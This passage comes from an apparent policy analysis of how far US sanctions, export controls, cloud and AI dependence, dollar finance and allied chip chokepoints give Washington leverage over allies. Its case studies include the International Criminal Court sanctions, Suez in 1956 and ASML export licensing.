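US sanctions mostly rely on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The president declares a national emergency over a foreign threat and signs an order describing whom the government may punish. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps a public list of sanctioned people and organisations. American citizens and companies may not supply those on the list with money, goods or services, including technology, unless OFAC licenses an exception. Donald Trump signed the order concerning the International Criminal Court on 6 February 2025, and OFAC's *International Criminal Court-Related Sanctions Regulations* (2025) set out detailed rules for it from 1 July. Breaking them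 can bring 20 years in prison or a $1 million fine, according to JusticeInfo, which gives company lawyers good reason to be cautious.

Export controls apply to technologies rather than people. Under the Export Control Reform Act, the Commerce Department can stop the supply of an American technology to a listed company, a country or a category of user, or for a type of use. It can revoke a licence "in whole or in part, without notice". ECFR points out that the controls may also bind foreign companies whose products contain American technology. A European cloud provider that runs on American chips and software is therefore less independent of the United States than its ownership suggests.

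Washington can target a single person with a sanction, but an export control on a whole product can affect many people besides its intended targets. When the Commerce Department barred foreigners from two Anthropic models in June 2026, the company had to disable them for everybody. The department later reversed the order.

American firms can challenge an order, but from a weak position. ECFR notes that the Supreme Court has limited lower courts' power to block presidential orders, and that Elon Musk faced threats to his companies' subsidies after he criticised Trump's budget bill. Foreigners can sue too. MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting* reports that three ICC judges are trying to overturn both their own sanctions and the order behind them. Even if they win, they will have spent months or years under sanctions.

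### How Washington can obtain data

In a criminal investigation, the authorities serve a CLOUD Act order on the provider, which must produce any data it controls. The provider can ask a court to narrow the order or to lift a ban on telling the customer. For intelligence, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government compel providers to help, in secret, with surveillance of foreigners abroad. That authority lapsed in June 2026, but Chavez explains that collection under existing certifications continues into 2027. Under Executive Order 12333, agencies can also tap foreign networks without any provider's help. They could do this even if allies bought no American cloud services, so this power doesn't come from dependence on those services.

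Few cases are known. Microsoft's report on legal demands for the second half of 2025 discloses that the company handed over content belonging to a European business customer. American law lets companies publish the number of national-security demands only in broad ranges and after a delay, so nobody outside the government can say how common they are. *Microsoft allegedly shared Dutch regulators' emails with US House*, a summary by the news aggregator Feedbagel, relays an allegation that, if true, makes Congress another route to allied governments' data.

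Access to an ally's data can show Washington how small an offer the ally would accept. This power differs from that of a cut-off, which does harm that Washington can offer to end in return for a concession. In the bargaining model of Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, the hegemon demands the most its target would give up because it already knows what that is. Real negotiators have to guess this limit, and reading the other side's emails would help them.

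### What contracts, keys and local operation can prevent

American cloud companies now sell protections against both demands for data and cut-offs of service. Some work quite well against demands for data, but none can stop a cut-off, because a sanctions order overrides any contract.

| Safeguard | If Washington orders a cut-off | If Washington demands data |
|---|---|---|
| A promise to fight in court | May delay or narrow the order, but a company that loses must obey | May narrow or defeat the demand |
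| Encryption keys that only the customer holds | No help, because the service still stops | The provider can hand over only scrambled files, unless the service has to read the data |
| Local data centres and staff | Can slow the cut-off and make it harder to hide | Little help if the American parent company can reach the data |
| Software that runs without a connection to the provider | Keeps some work going for a time | Helps if the provider has no other way in |
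| A copy of the provider's code in a third country | Gives local partners a chance to continue the service | No help |

Microsoft has offered versions of all five. In April 2025 its president, Brad Smith, promised to go to court if any government ordered the company to suspend cloud operations in Europe, according to *The Transatlantic Tech Clash*, an analysis from the Washington think-tank CSIS. Chavez adds that Microsoft will keep a copy of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use. It is unclear whether those partners could run and update a huge cloud platform from that copy, since nobody has had to try.

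Customer-held encryption keys are the strongest protection for stored files, but they don't generally hide who contacted whom and when. They are also of limited use for AI, because text has to be decrypted before a language model can read it. Confidential computing, which uses special hardware to shield data while a program works on it, is closing this gap for running models, but Chavez considers it incomplete, especially for large-scale training. A government that encrypts its archive and then asks an American AI model to summarise it may have given up much of the protection.

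Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, described several of these safeguards to MPs in February 2026. He told them there was "very little argument" for cutting off an ally, according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, replied that the Americans had been threatening to invade Greenland.

### The International Criminal Court

The MPs were also interested in the email account of Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. In 2024 the court had issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. Trump's order of February 2025 put sanctions on Khan. That May, the Associated Press reported, citing court staff, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider (Quell, 2025, *Trump’s sanctions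 on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work*).

Microsoft told Danish media that it had been in touch with the court throughout the process that led to the official's disconnection, and that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025) records a parliamentary question about the case in June 2025 and the British government's answer in July, which referred to Microsoft's denial. Milward went further in his evidence to MPs, saying that the court, not Microsoft, had made the decision. Microsoft later apologised for an inaccuracy and asked Parliament to correct the record, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*, which summarises a report in the technology publication The Register. Chavez explains that, in the meantime, Microsoft was reported to have warned the court to disconnect Khan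 or lose its service entirely.

If that is right, the conflicting reports are easier to reconcile. The court's own administrators may well have closed the one mailbox to keep all the others, so Microsoft may never have suspended the court's service. That choice is very close to the one in Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger's model, where a customer must comply or lose everything the hegemon controls.

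Washington then extended the sanctions beyond Khan, listing eight judges and two deputy prosecutors by December 2025 and adding the court's president, Tomoko Akane of Japan, in 2026. According to Feedbagel, a Slovenian judge lost access to Apple, Amazon and travel-booking services. The ban is so broad that OFAC had to issue separate licences for certain legal services and for emergency medical care, as its *Counter Narcotics Designations; International Criminal Court-related Designations* shows.

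Money played a large part in the case, although it is usually described as one about technology. Khan found a new email provider, but his bank accounts in Britain, his home country, were blocked, which may well be worse for an individual than losing an email account.

The clearest evidence against the thesis came on 9 October 2026, when the United States put sanctions on the court itself. Secretary of State Marco Rubio spoke of "crippling its ability to operate". Court officials had feared this step most, because it could have removed nearly all their software at once. But the Treasury exempted information technology services, according to *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026), a summary of a Dutch newspaper report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, says that American firms may go on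 supplying, developing and maintaining the court's business software under a licence with no end date. The State Department told the newspaper that sanctions often include exemptions when these serve American economic and security interests.

When Washington set out to cripple a court that runs on American software, it issued a licence that let the court keep using the software. It may have wanted to protect American companies' reputation as suppliers. The exemption also keeps the court's files with firms that American law can reach, though there is no evidence that this was the motive. The decision fits poorly with the idea that technology is the easiest form of leverage to use. Washington can still withdraw the licence, however, so the court has to plan for losing access.

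American pressure also extended beyond American technology. CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе. ИТ-компании рвут связи с Международным уголовным судом* (2026) reported that ProcoliX, a Dutch provider of cloud services and secure email, gave up its contracts with the court because it feared US sanctions. Choosing a European supplier therefore did not make a European customer safer. Losing its bank or its American suppliers would probably have hurt ProcoliX more than losing the court's business. If so, the pressure that led to this cut-off was at least partly financial. There is also an unconfirmed claim that Microsoft itself left early. Azernews' *Microsoft ends cooperation with ICC* (2026) attributes it to a defence lawyer quoted by the Russian agency TASS. The later exemption for American IT firms doesn't settle whether the claim is true.

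The sanctions have won few concessions so far. They slowed the prosecutor's office in the first months, but Benjamin Thorne, a legal scholar at the University of Reading, told JusticeInfo that they hadn't stopped its investigations. After 20 months of pressure, the court still insisted that it would carry out its mandate, and Washington had resorted to harsher measures. The demand itself explains much of this, because a court that dropped cases whenever a powerful government objected would have little reason to exist. Even a severe loss of services may therefore not be enough to make it give in.

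The United States is now pressing the court's members as well. *US hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions* (Lee, 2026) reports that Rubio expects allies to join the American campaign. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, replied that his country stood firm in defence of the court, but he welcomed the six months before the sanctions fully apply, which end in April 2027, as a chance for dialogue.

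This evidence supports the fourth premise for individual targets, since Washington can do real damage to a single person. There is no precedent for doing this to a whole allied country. The ICC is a poor guide to how that would go, because it cannot retaliate by closing a market or imposing tariffs.

### When the company decides

Microsoft acted under legal pressure, but a company can also restrict a service because its owner wants to. Starlink in Ukraine is the best-known example. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's deputy prime minister, called the satellite network the blood of the country's communications. SpaceX, which runs Starlink, limited how Ukraine could use it, and Chavez notes that the company needed no American order to do so. Musk, who controls SpaceX, said Ukraine's "entire frontline" could collapse without the service. When Poland's foreign minister suggested looking for another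 supplier, Musk told him there was no substitute.

During negotiations over Ukraine's minerals, American officials threatened to cut off Starlink unless Kyiv agreed to a deal, according to ECFR. Ukraine signed an agreement in April 2025, but Washington had also interrupted weapons deliveries and intelligence-sharing that spring, so the effect of the Starlink threat alone is unclear.

An American company's discretion over whom it serves doesn't automatically give Washington power. SpaceX could refuse a customer whom Washington wanted to help, or keep serving one whom Washington would rather pressure informally. Firm exit rights in a contract and systems that are easy to move give an ally some protection against an unpredictable owner, but much less against a government that can give the same order to every American supplier.

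Companies also have discretion when they interpret sanctions. A firm that isn't sure what counts as a forbidden service may cancel more than the law requires, which lawyers call overcompliance. The Dutch government has been talking to the court's suppliers to prevent this. Overcompliance gives sanctions more effect than Washington ordered, but it also leaves Washington with less control, because it can't easily tell each supplier where to stop.

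### Would the cloud keep running for months?

One objection to the kill-switch argument is that a shutdown would not take effect immediately. CSIS cites 2025 statements that cloud services would keep running for at least six months after an order to cut them off, and the strategist Ansgar Baums has suggested American cloud companies might offer such a delay as part of a package to reassure customers. Diplomats could use those six months to settle the dispute.

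The delay would be valuable, but customers can't count on it. Even if a company promises six months, the government can require it to stop sooner. The court itself got 180 days to keep its operations going, with no deadline for its IT services. But for two judges whom the United States listed on 18 December 2025, the licence for winding down business expired 30 days later, on 17 January, according to OFAC. Export-control licences need not come with any notice. Washington makes a political choice about how much time customers get, and it can make that choice part of the threat.

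Six months' notice of losing a service would mainly reduce what Keohane and Nye call sensitivity, the harm before a country has had time to adjust. A ministry could copy its data, move its email and decide which services to save first. Much of its vulnerability would remain, because it probably couldn't rebuild a specialised system that took years to develop. A government that expects to lose a service in six months therefore has a reason to negotiate before then.

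But delay also weakens the threat by giving the customer time to go to court, find allies or threaten retaliation, and by giving American companies six months to lobby against losing the business. A sudden outage would leave no time for any of this. The objection therefore counts against versions of the thesis in which an ally has to surrender within days, but it doesn't defeat the thesis itself.

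### Whether AI widens the gap

Besch and Varma's forecast depends most on its last premise, which has the least evidence behind it. They argue that rapid American progress in AI has increased Europe's disadvantage and draws European talent to the United States. They don't estimate how much an ally would lose if it had to use weaker models. They also write that Europe has more of the necessary capital, talent and industry than the present gap suggests, so it has room to catch up.

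There is good reason to think AI will make a cut-off more damaging. A ministry that loses access to a hosted model also loses later versions, so its disadvantage grows as long as American models keep improving. A customer cut off from a database or an email service mostly needs a replacement that does the same job.

AI may weaken other kinds of dependence. If coding agents make it easier to change cloud provider, as the CMA expects, an ally might come to rely more on American models while finding it easier to leave the American clouds where it runs everything else.

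An ally that lost American models could fall back on open-weight ones, and how much worse off it would be depends on the task. An older model would probably be good enough for a chatbot that answers questions from government guidance, but it may not be for cyber defence, because the attacker may have the newest one. British and American testers also found the open-weight Kimi K3 far behind the best closed models at hacking. The case for AI as a source of leverage is therefore strongest in security, which Besch and Varma expect technology to overtake as a source of power. If allied armies come to depend on American models, technology will have become part of the security guarantee, and it will be hard to say which of the two gives Washington its power.

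## The view that control of the dollar is the stronger lever

Economists who have measured American power give finance a larger role than Besch and Varma do. In the data that Clayton and colleagues use, financial services make up about 5 percent of what the average country spends on inputs. If the United States withheld everything it sells to that country, financial services would account for more than 40 percent of the damage under their formula. For China the figure is about a tenth.

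Matteo Maggiori, one of the three economists, explained why finance is such an important source of power in an interview with Singh (2026), *Matteo Maggiori on Geoeconomic Power & the U.S. Dollar’s Role*. He emphasizes mundane services such as payment systems and the safekeeping of shares and bonds. They are hard to leave, the substitutes are poor, and every industry needs them, because even a car maker has to pay its suppliers. He compares finance with oil, where a single producer has little power because its customers can buy elsewhere. OPEC, the producers' cartel, had a great deal of power at its peak because it controlled so many sources at once. Maggiori concludes that power comes more from dominating a market than from technological sophistication.

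If he is right, having the best AI model gives Washington less leverage than people assume, because what an ally loses if cut off depends on how good the next-best model is and who can supply it. Past use of the two levers also supports the view that the dollar is stronger. Chavez notes that cut-offs are more common in banking than in technology. In 1956 Washington used financial pressure to help make a major ally withdraw its army, far more than any known technology cut-off has achieved.

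### Where American and Chinese power comes from

Clayton and colleagues use trade and production data for 2019, the last year before the pandemic, and find similar patterns in 2015 and 2022. In their estimates, the United States acting alone can order only its own banks to stop handling a target's payments, while the United States acting with its coalition of allies can also enlist SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative. China's coalition consists of China, Russia, Belarus, Syria and Iran.

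The table shows how much of the average country's foreign purchases each side controls, and the fall in profits, in log points, that the formula gives for these averages. "Other inputs" covers all goods and non-financial services.

| Who withholds supplies | Share of foreign finance | Share of other foreign inputs | Loss from finance | Loss from other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 22% | 9% | 1.1 | 1.5 |
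| US-led coalition | 78% | 54% | 7.2 | 11.0 |
| China alone | 5% | 12% | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| China-led coalition | 5% | 16% | 0.2 | 2.7 |

In many countries the US-led coalition's share of foreign finance is above 80 or 90 percent. The coalition's share is three and a half times the American share, but its financial power is more than six times as great, because power rises steeply as a share nears full control. Most of what people call American financial power would therefore disappear if the allies refused to take part.

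The paper's figures support a narrower claim than its summary's statement that American power "relies on financial services". Finance distinguishes American power from Chinese power and does far more damage per dollar of spending than anything else, but it isn't the larger part of American power over most countries. Of the 36 countries for which the economists list the power of the United States acting alone, finance outweighs all other inputs in only four: the United Arab Emirates, Thailand, Britain and Romania. When the coalition acts together, finance's share of the total rises for only 8 of the 25 countries that appear in both versions of the tables, because the coalition also controls much of the world's manufacturing. The economists nevertheless write that finance contributes more of the power in that case.

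None of this puts technology ahead, because the paper counts it among the other inputs and gives no separate figure for it.

The results also depend on how replaceable finance is, which nobody knows precisely. Clayton and colleagues base their elasticity of 1.78 for finance on earlier estimates of 1.6 for financial services and 2.2 for insurance. They also try values from 1.2 to 6 for finance and from 2 to 8 for other inputs. For the average country, a finance elasticity of 1.2 would raise finance's share of American power to nearly 80 percent, and one of 3 would cut it to about a fifth. If the finance elasticity stayed at 1.78 and the elasticity of other inputs fell to 2, finance would contribute only 13 percent.

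The data also combine different kinds of financial services. Of the $175 billion in such services that the United States exported in 2023, $62 billion came from managing foreigners' investments and only $29 billion from the category that includes electronic transfers. A foreign pension fund that lost its New York manager could hire another, but a bank that couldn't make payments would have to close. Clayton and colleagues suspect that combining these services hides how concentrated payments are, which would make their estimates of financial power too low.

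### How Washington used the pound against Britain

Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal Company in July 1956. Israel invaded Egypt on 29 October, and Britain and France attacked two days later, against American wishes. Britain's weak point was its currency, as Boughton (2001) explains in *Was Suez in 1956 the First Financial Crisis of the Twenty-First Century?* The government had committed to a rate of $2.80 to the pound, so when investors sold pounds, the Bank of England had to buy them with its dollar reserves. The Bank tried to keep at least $2 billion in reserve because it thought investors would take anything less as a sign of coming devaluation.

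Britain had a current account surplus throughout the year, but the attack on Egypt turned a slow loss of reserves into a run. Harold Macmillan, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, had expected the Americans to help. In mid-November he told Winthrop Aldrich, the American ambassador in London, what he needed to get through the next few months. Aldrich's *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Kingdom* records that he wanted $400 million or $500 million from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and hoped to borrow another $600 million from the Federal Reserve against American securities that the British Treasury owned, worth about $900 million. Both plans depended on Washington's goodwill, so owning American assets did not solve Britain's problem.

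On 22 November Macmillan appealed to George Humphrey, the US Treasury Secretary, in a message reproduced in The National Archives' *Suez and the United States*. He wrote that it would be "a major victory for the communists" if the quarrel ended in economic disaster for the free world. Humphrey replied that Britain would get support when it was "conforming to rather than defying the United Nations", which had called for a ceasefire and a withdrawal. The British cabinet had already agreed to the ceasefire on 6 November, but Washington also wanted the troops out.

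Macmillan was also running out of time. On 4 December he would have to announce that reserves had fallen below $2 billion, and unless he could announce a rescue at the same time, the pound would probably lose its fixed rate. On 3 December the government said it would withdraw its last troops by 22 December. The same day Humphrey, who had been insisting that the IMF couldn't afford a large loan, proposed one of $1.3 billion, with $561 million available at once and $739 million on stand-by. The stand-by money was mainly meant to impress the markets. When the opposition complained about the size of the debt, a minister answered that Britain had so far borrowed only the first part, according to Hansard (1956).

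The Suez crisis of 1956 is the best historical evidence for the dollar view. In five weeks, Washington got a large ally to reverse a military decision that mattered intensely to its government. Investors were already selling pounds, so Washington only had to withhold its help and didn't have to cut Britain off from anything. But Britain was under other pressures too. The United Nations had condemned the operation by a large majority, and the canal's closure had made oil scarcer and more expensive in dollars, so nobody can say how long Britain would have held out with a sounder currency.

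Washington couldn't repeat this in the same form today, because the Bank of England no longer has a fixed exchange rate to defend. The nearest modern equivalent would be a panic in which European banks ran short of dollars and the Federal Reserve declined to supply them through its swap lines. Clayton and colleagues' figures don't cover emergency loans, only the loss of financial services that a country buys in ordinary times. In a crisis, dollar leverage could be much greater than they estimate.

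### A Swiss bank that closed within a day

MBaer was a private bank in Zurich with about 700 client relationships and 4.9 billion Swiss francs in client assets. On 26 February 2026 the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) declared it a "primary money laundering concern". In its Federal Register notice (2026), FinCEN accused the bank of handling money for years from Venezuelan corruption and from Russian and Iranian illicit activity. It proposed to bar American banks from holding a correspondent account for MBaer, which is an account one bank keeps with another to make payments abroad. American banks would also have to take reasonable steps to refuse payments involving MBaer that arrived through another foreign bank, to keep it from getting around the ban.

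The Treasury didn't need a court judgment for this. Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act requires only "reasonable grounds", which can rest on secret information, and consultation with other parts of the government. The public had until 1 April to comment, but on 27 February MBaer dropped an appeal in the Swiss courts and went into liquidation, and Washington never finalised the measure. The bank said it had enough assets to repay everyone, but for the time being it could pay only in Swiss francs, up to 100,000 per client, according to Kayhan Life's *Swiss to Wind Down Private Bank That US Accused of Money Laundering*.

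People who cite the MBaer case as proof of the dollar's power tend to leave out the Swiss regulator's action. FINMA (2026) had withdrawn the bank's licence and ordered its liquidation three weeks before the American announcement. Its investigator had found that 98 percent of the assets the bank had most recently taken in came from high-risk clients. The bank appealed, and the court stopped FINMA from enforcing the order or publishing it. On the day of the American announcement, FINMA's *Measures at MBaer Merchant Bank AG* (2026) still described the measures as blocked.

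MBaer was already failing, and Washington's draft rule removed the point of an appeal that might otherwise have kept it open for months. That is still an impressive effect for a draft that required almost nothing of the United States, and Latvia's ABLV had closed in 2018 after a similar accusation. The International Criminal Court, by comparison, was still working after 20 months of sanctions. But banks are unusually fragile, because clients who fear that their money will be stuck have every reason to leave at once. Swiss regulators also wanted MBaer closed, so the case provides little evidence about whether Washington could have forced Switzerland to do something it opposed.

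### How Russia prepared

Financial power is also easier to lose than it looks, because even a small alternative removes much of it. Clayton, Coppola and colleagues cite Russia's preparations as an example.

After Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and Western governments imposed a first round of sanctions, Moscow built SPFS, its own system for sending messages between banks, and connected to Chinese payment systems. The US-led coalition's share of the financial services that Russia bought abroad fell from about 93 percent to 84 percent. Clayton and colleagues estimate that the coalition's financial power over Russia roughly halved. By their formula, the lower share alone would have cut that power by about a third. The rest of the decline came from Russia spending less of its money on foreign finance of any kind.

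When the coalition later disconnected Russian banks from SWIFT, those banks therefore had another way to exchange payment instructions. It was less efficient than SWIFT and few foreign banks used it, but the economists think it helps explain why the sanctions after 2022 had less effect than many expected.

The evidence for this is inconclusive, as Clayton and colleagues acknowledge. They compare four versions of the data, and in one of them the coalition's share hardly changes. In another, based on Russia's own reports, it falls, recovers and then drops to zero, possibly because Russia stopped reporting. They add that all four versions probably omit some of Russia's dealings with China.

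If this account is broadly right, it weakens the dollar view, because Russia built its own payment system in eight years with software that a determined government can write for itself. Europe would start with more than Russia had, including large banks, a widely used currency and SWIFT's headquarters. It has found advanced chips much harder to produce. Control of the dollar may take effect faster than control of chips but not last as long.

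### How much of this applies to allies

In the coalition figures, the allies join the United States in making the threat, so the figures for the United States acting alone are a better guide to its power over them. The table gives some of these figures, again as falls in profits in log points, alongside China's power over the same countries.

| Ally | Loss from finance | Loss from other inputs | Total | Finance's part | China's total |
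|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 3.1 | 8.7 | 11.7 | 26% | 1.6 |
| Britain | 1.8 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 59% | 1.3 |
| South Korea | 0.4 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 18% | 3.1 |
| Denmark | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 26% | 1.3 |
| Japan | 0.8 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 42% | 1.7 |
| Australia | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 29% | 1.9 |
| Romania | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 70% | 0.9 |
| Poland | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 26% | 1.9 |

These numbers are small, except for Canada's. On the paper's simplest assumption, profits are a fifth of national income, so Britain would lose about 0.6 percent of its income if it could no longer buy anything from the United States. Finance makes up the larger part of Britain's figure, probably because the City of London does so much business with New York, but not of the figures for Canada, Japan or South Korea. In the table, China also has more power than the United States over South Korea, Australia, Romania and Poland. That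 is hard to believe given how those governments deal with Washington, and I take it as a sign of how much the estimates leave out, especially military protection.

They also leave out part of the dollar's reach. When a London bank sells a client a dollar payment, the trade figures count a British service, although the bank usually needs an American correspondent bank to complete it. The MBaer proposal shows how Washington can use that link to make foreign banks enforce its decisions. The International Criminal Court's prosecutor lost the use of his British accounts. So allied banks may well act as part of the coalition against a person or company in an allied country, and the higher figures are then closer to the truth. An allied government is better protected because it can press its own banks to keep serving it.

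The estimates are weakest for technology. Their latest data are for 2022, and ChatGPT was released in the last weeks of that year, so they include almost no spending on the AI models that allies now use. When the economists divide the economy into industries, they give computers and electronics an elasticity of 6.4 in one version and 8.1 in another. These values treat the whole category as fairly easy to replace, which may be true of laptops but not of Nvidia's best processors. Clayton and colleagues themselves expect the forces that make finance powerful to also apply to information technology and AI.

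### When one order cuts off both

Supporters of the dollar view point out that when Washington has cut named people off from American technology, it has mostly done so under the sanctions law it also uses to freeze bank accounts. A single Treasury listing stops both a person's email account and their payment card. These supporters therefore see the loss of technology as just one more effect of a financial sanction.

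However, the shared law doesn't show which loss hurts more. Microsoft is an American company, so it would have to obey a sanctions order even if nobody outside the United States used dollars. The dollar matters more for companies that Washington can't command directly, such as ProcoliX, the Dutch provider that dropped the International Criminal Court. Financial power can extend a technology cut-off to such suppliers, which American technology law might not reach.

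The overlap is also limited to named targets. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order on two Anthropic models was based on export-control law and, as Chavez stresses, named nobody. Section 311, the law behind the MBaer proposal, works only through banks and does not affect a target's software. If Washington wanted to keep advanced chips or models from a whole allied country, it would rely on export controls, and access to dollars would not help that country buy them. Threats against whole countries are therefore the better test of which lever is stronger, and the clearest success among them so far, Suez, came from financial pressure.

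## The view that dependence runs both ways

Both rankings start from what Washington can withhold, but American AI companies also rely on a few foreign suppliers for almost every advanced processor they use. A factory in Taiwan makes Nvidia's processors with Dutch machines and Japanese chemicals, then joins them to memory that comes mostly from South Korea. If any of these suppliers stopped, American data centres would soon stop expanding. In *Why the United States Needs Europe*, Bosticco (2026) calls Europe "both a vast market and a coproducer of U.S. technology" and wants Washington to offer its allies a stake in that technology instead of exploiting their dependence.

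### What American AI companies buy abroad

The table lists four of these inputs. The shares are rough industry estimates for 2025, and the replacement times are rougher because nobody has yet had to replace any of these suppliers.

| Input | Main suppliers | Time to replace | What American AI companies would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the finest circuits | ASML (Netherlands), 100% | Probably more than a decade | New advanced chip factories and, in time, the existing ones |
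| Advanced chipmaking and packaging | TSMC (Taiwan), about 90% | Four years or more per factory | Nearly all new AI processors |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), about 80% | Several years | Most new AI processors, which are useless without it |
| Light-sensitive chemicals and the machines that apply them | Japanese companies, about 90% | Several years, much of it for testing | Output at every advanced factory once stocks ran out |

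ASML has the strongest position of the four. Every leading processor from Nvidia, AMD and Apple depends on its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines (Casteels, 2026, *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*). The company took roughly two decades to bring the technology into mass production. A factory that already owned the machines could keep using them without ASML, but not for long. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes engineers who work full-time at customers' factories, calibrating tools and swapping parts, and cites experts who think the machines would be useless within a year without this help.

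TSMC's factory in Arizona gives some idea of how long replacement takes. The company announced it in 2020 and began mass production in late 2024, even though it already knew how to make the chips. A rival would have to learn that too. Packaging, the step that joins the processor to its memory, still happens mostly in Taiwan.

Of the four, Taiwan has the most valuable chokepoint but the least freedom to use it. The Netherlands is in NATO, and Japan and South Korea have defence treaties with the United States. Washington ended its treaty with Taiwan after recognising Beijing, and a 1979 act of Congress keeps American arms sales going without promising to defend the island. Taiwan relies on those weapons to deter a Chinese invasion, so it can hardly threaten to stop supplying Nvidia.

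In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tried to pressure South Korea by tightening export controls on three materials that Korean chipmakers needed. Tokyo went on granting licences, so the controls fell far short of an embargo. The Korean factories kept running, their owners looked for other suppliers, and Seoul didn't back down at the time.

Europe's strengths also go beyond ASML. The German Marshall Fund's *A Transatlantic Tech Partnership* adds German lasers, which chipmaking requires, and mobile-network equipment from Ericsson and Nokia, which dominate the American market for radio access equipment. But chip factories depend just as much on American equipment, such as the Lam Research etching machines and Applied Materials measuring systems mentioned in the Fund's *Transatlantic Cooperation on Semiconductors*, and none of these countries, including the United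 States, can make an advanced chip alone.

### The memory shortage of 2026

High-bandwidth memory holds a model's parameters while the model runs, and how fast data moves between memory and processor usually determines how many requests the model can serve. Every kind of memory was in very short supply in 2026. Prices rose by about 90 percent in the first quarter, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, and forecasters expected data centres to account for 70 percent of the year's demand. The United States makes very little memory itself. According to the same paper, the shortage is widely expected to last well into the 2030s.

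Customers normally look for another supplier when a price nearly doubles, but memory buyers had almost no alternatives. This is good evidence that memory has a low elasticity of substitution in the short run. The figures cover both ordinary and high-bandwidth memory, so they don't measure how much worse a deliberate Korean embargo would be.

The shortage also gives more power to Samsung and SK Hynix than to the South Korean government. The big American cloud companies have signed long-term contracts that guarantee them priority, so to withhold memory, Seoul would have to make its two most important companies break contracts with their best customers. The two companies also have few other places to sell their most advanced memory, so they would lose more by refusing to sell to the Americans. In December 2024 Washington put export controls on high-bandwidth memory to keep it from China, the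 largest alternative market.

### How American law covers goods made abroad

American export law covers many products that never enter the United States. TIMEWELL (2026), a Japanese company's guide to the rules, distinguishes the two ways the law does this.

The older way is to count American content. The maker of a foreign product needs an American licence to ship it to certain countries if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value. This share, called the *de minimis* threshold, is often 25 percent.

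The *foreign direct product rule* looks instead at how a company made the product. There are 11 versions of it, and they broadly ask three things:

1. Did the product come directly from certain American technology or software, or from a factory or major machine that did?
2. Is it a type of product that this version of the rule covers?
3. Is it going to a country, company or use that this version covers?

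If the answer to each question is yes, the foreign maker needs a licence from Washington, even if the product contains no American parts. For example, American law can forbid a Korean company from selling a blacklisted Chinese firm a chip designed with American software, even if the chip never enters the United States. A company that ignored the rule could face fines, lose access to American technology and even have its assets seized, according to ChinaTalk.

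The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the rule to many chipmaking machines. It covers machines made with American technology and machines containing a chip that requires American technology to make. Nearly every modern machine contains such a chip, so Washington could claim authority over almost any chipmaking tool in the world.

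TIMEWELL notes that the equipment rules exempt shipments from Japan, and the Netherlands received the same treatment. These exemptions are some of the best evidence that allied chokepoints matter in Washington, because the Commerce Department had given itself the legal power to overrule both governments and still preferred their cooperation.

### What Washington asked of the Dutch

Washington first tried to keep ASML's EUV machines out of China before it had this power. The Commerce Department audited the machine and found that less than 25 percent of its content was American, according to a source cited in Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*. American officials could not block the sale directly, so they pressed the Dutch government to do it. Casteels recounts that the Dutch government withdrew the export licence in 2019, after Prime Minister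 Mark Rutte visited the White House.

American components therefore didn't give Washington the legal veto in 2019 that people often describe, but they did give it another source of pressure. An ASML division in San Diego, which grew out of the American company Cymer, develops and builds the light source that an EUV machine needs to print anything. The United States can control the light source's export from California however small a part of the finished machine it is, and the Dutch government had to take that into account whether or not anyone mentioned it.

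The next requests concerned deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older type that can still make fairly advanced chips. The Dutch began to restrict some of them in 2023. Washington then imposed its own controls on two more models, the 1970i and 1980i, and the Dutch government matched them the following year, as the South China Morning Post reported. It later did much the same for some measuring and inspection equipment. Tom's Hardware's *Netherlands tightens export controls on sanctioned semiconductor equipment* explains that ASML would then apply for its licences in The Hague instead of Washington. The Dutch government kept its authority over licensing by adopting controls that Washington had already imposed.

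CEPA's *Europe Doubles Down on Semiconductor Strengths* treats Dutch licensing as a sign of European leverage. The licensing may give Europe leverage over China, but it is weak evidence of leverage over the United States, which had asked for the restrictions.

Servicing is a better example of Dutch resistance. In April 2024 the Biden administration sent a delegation to get the Dutch to stop ASML from repairing machines it had already sold to China, according to Fortune (2024). American toolmakers already had to refuse such work at advanced Chinese factories. In January 2025 the Dutch prime minister, Dick Schoof, told Bloomberg that Biden had pushed "very hard" and that he expected the same from Trump (*Trump to Push Hard on ASML Export Controls, Dutch Premier Says*, 2025). When Congress took up the matter in 2026, ASML was still servicing the machines.

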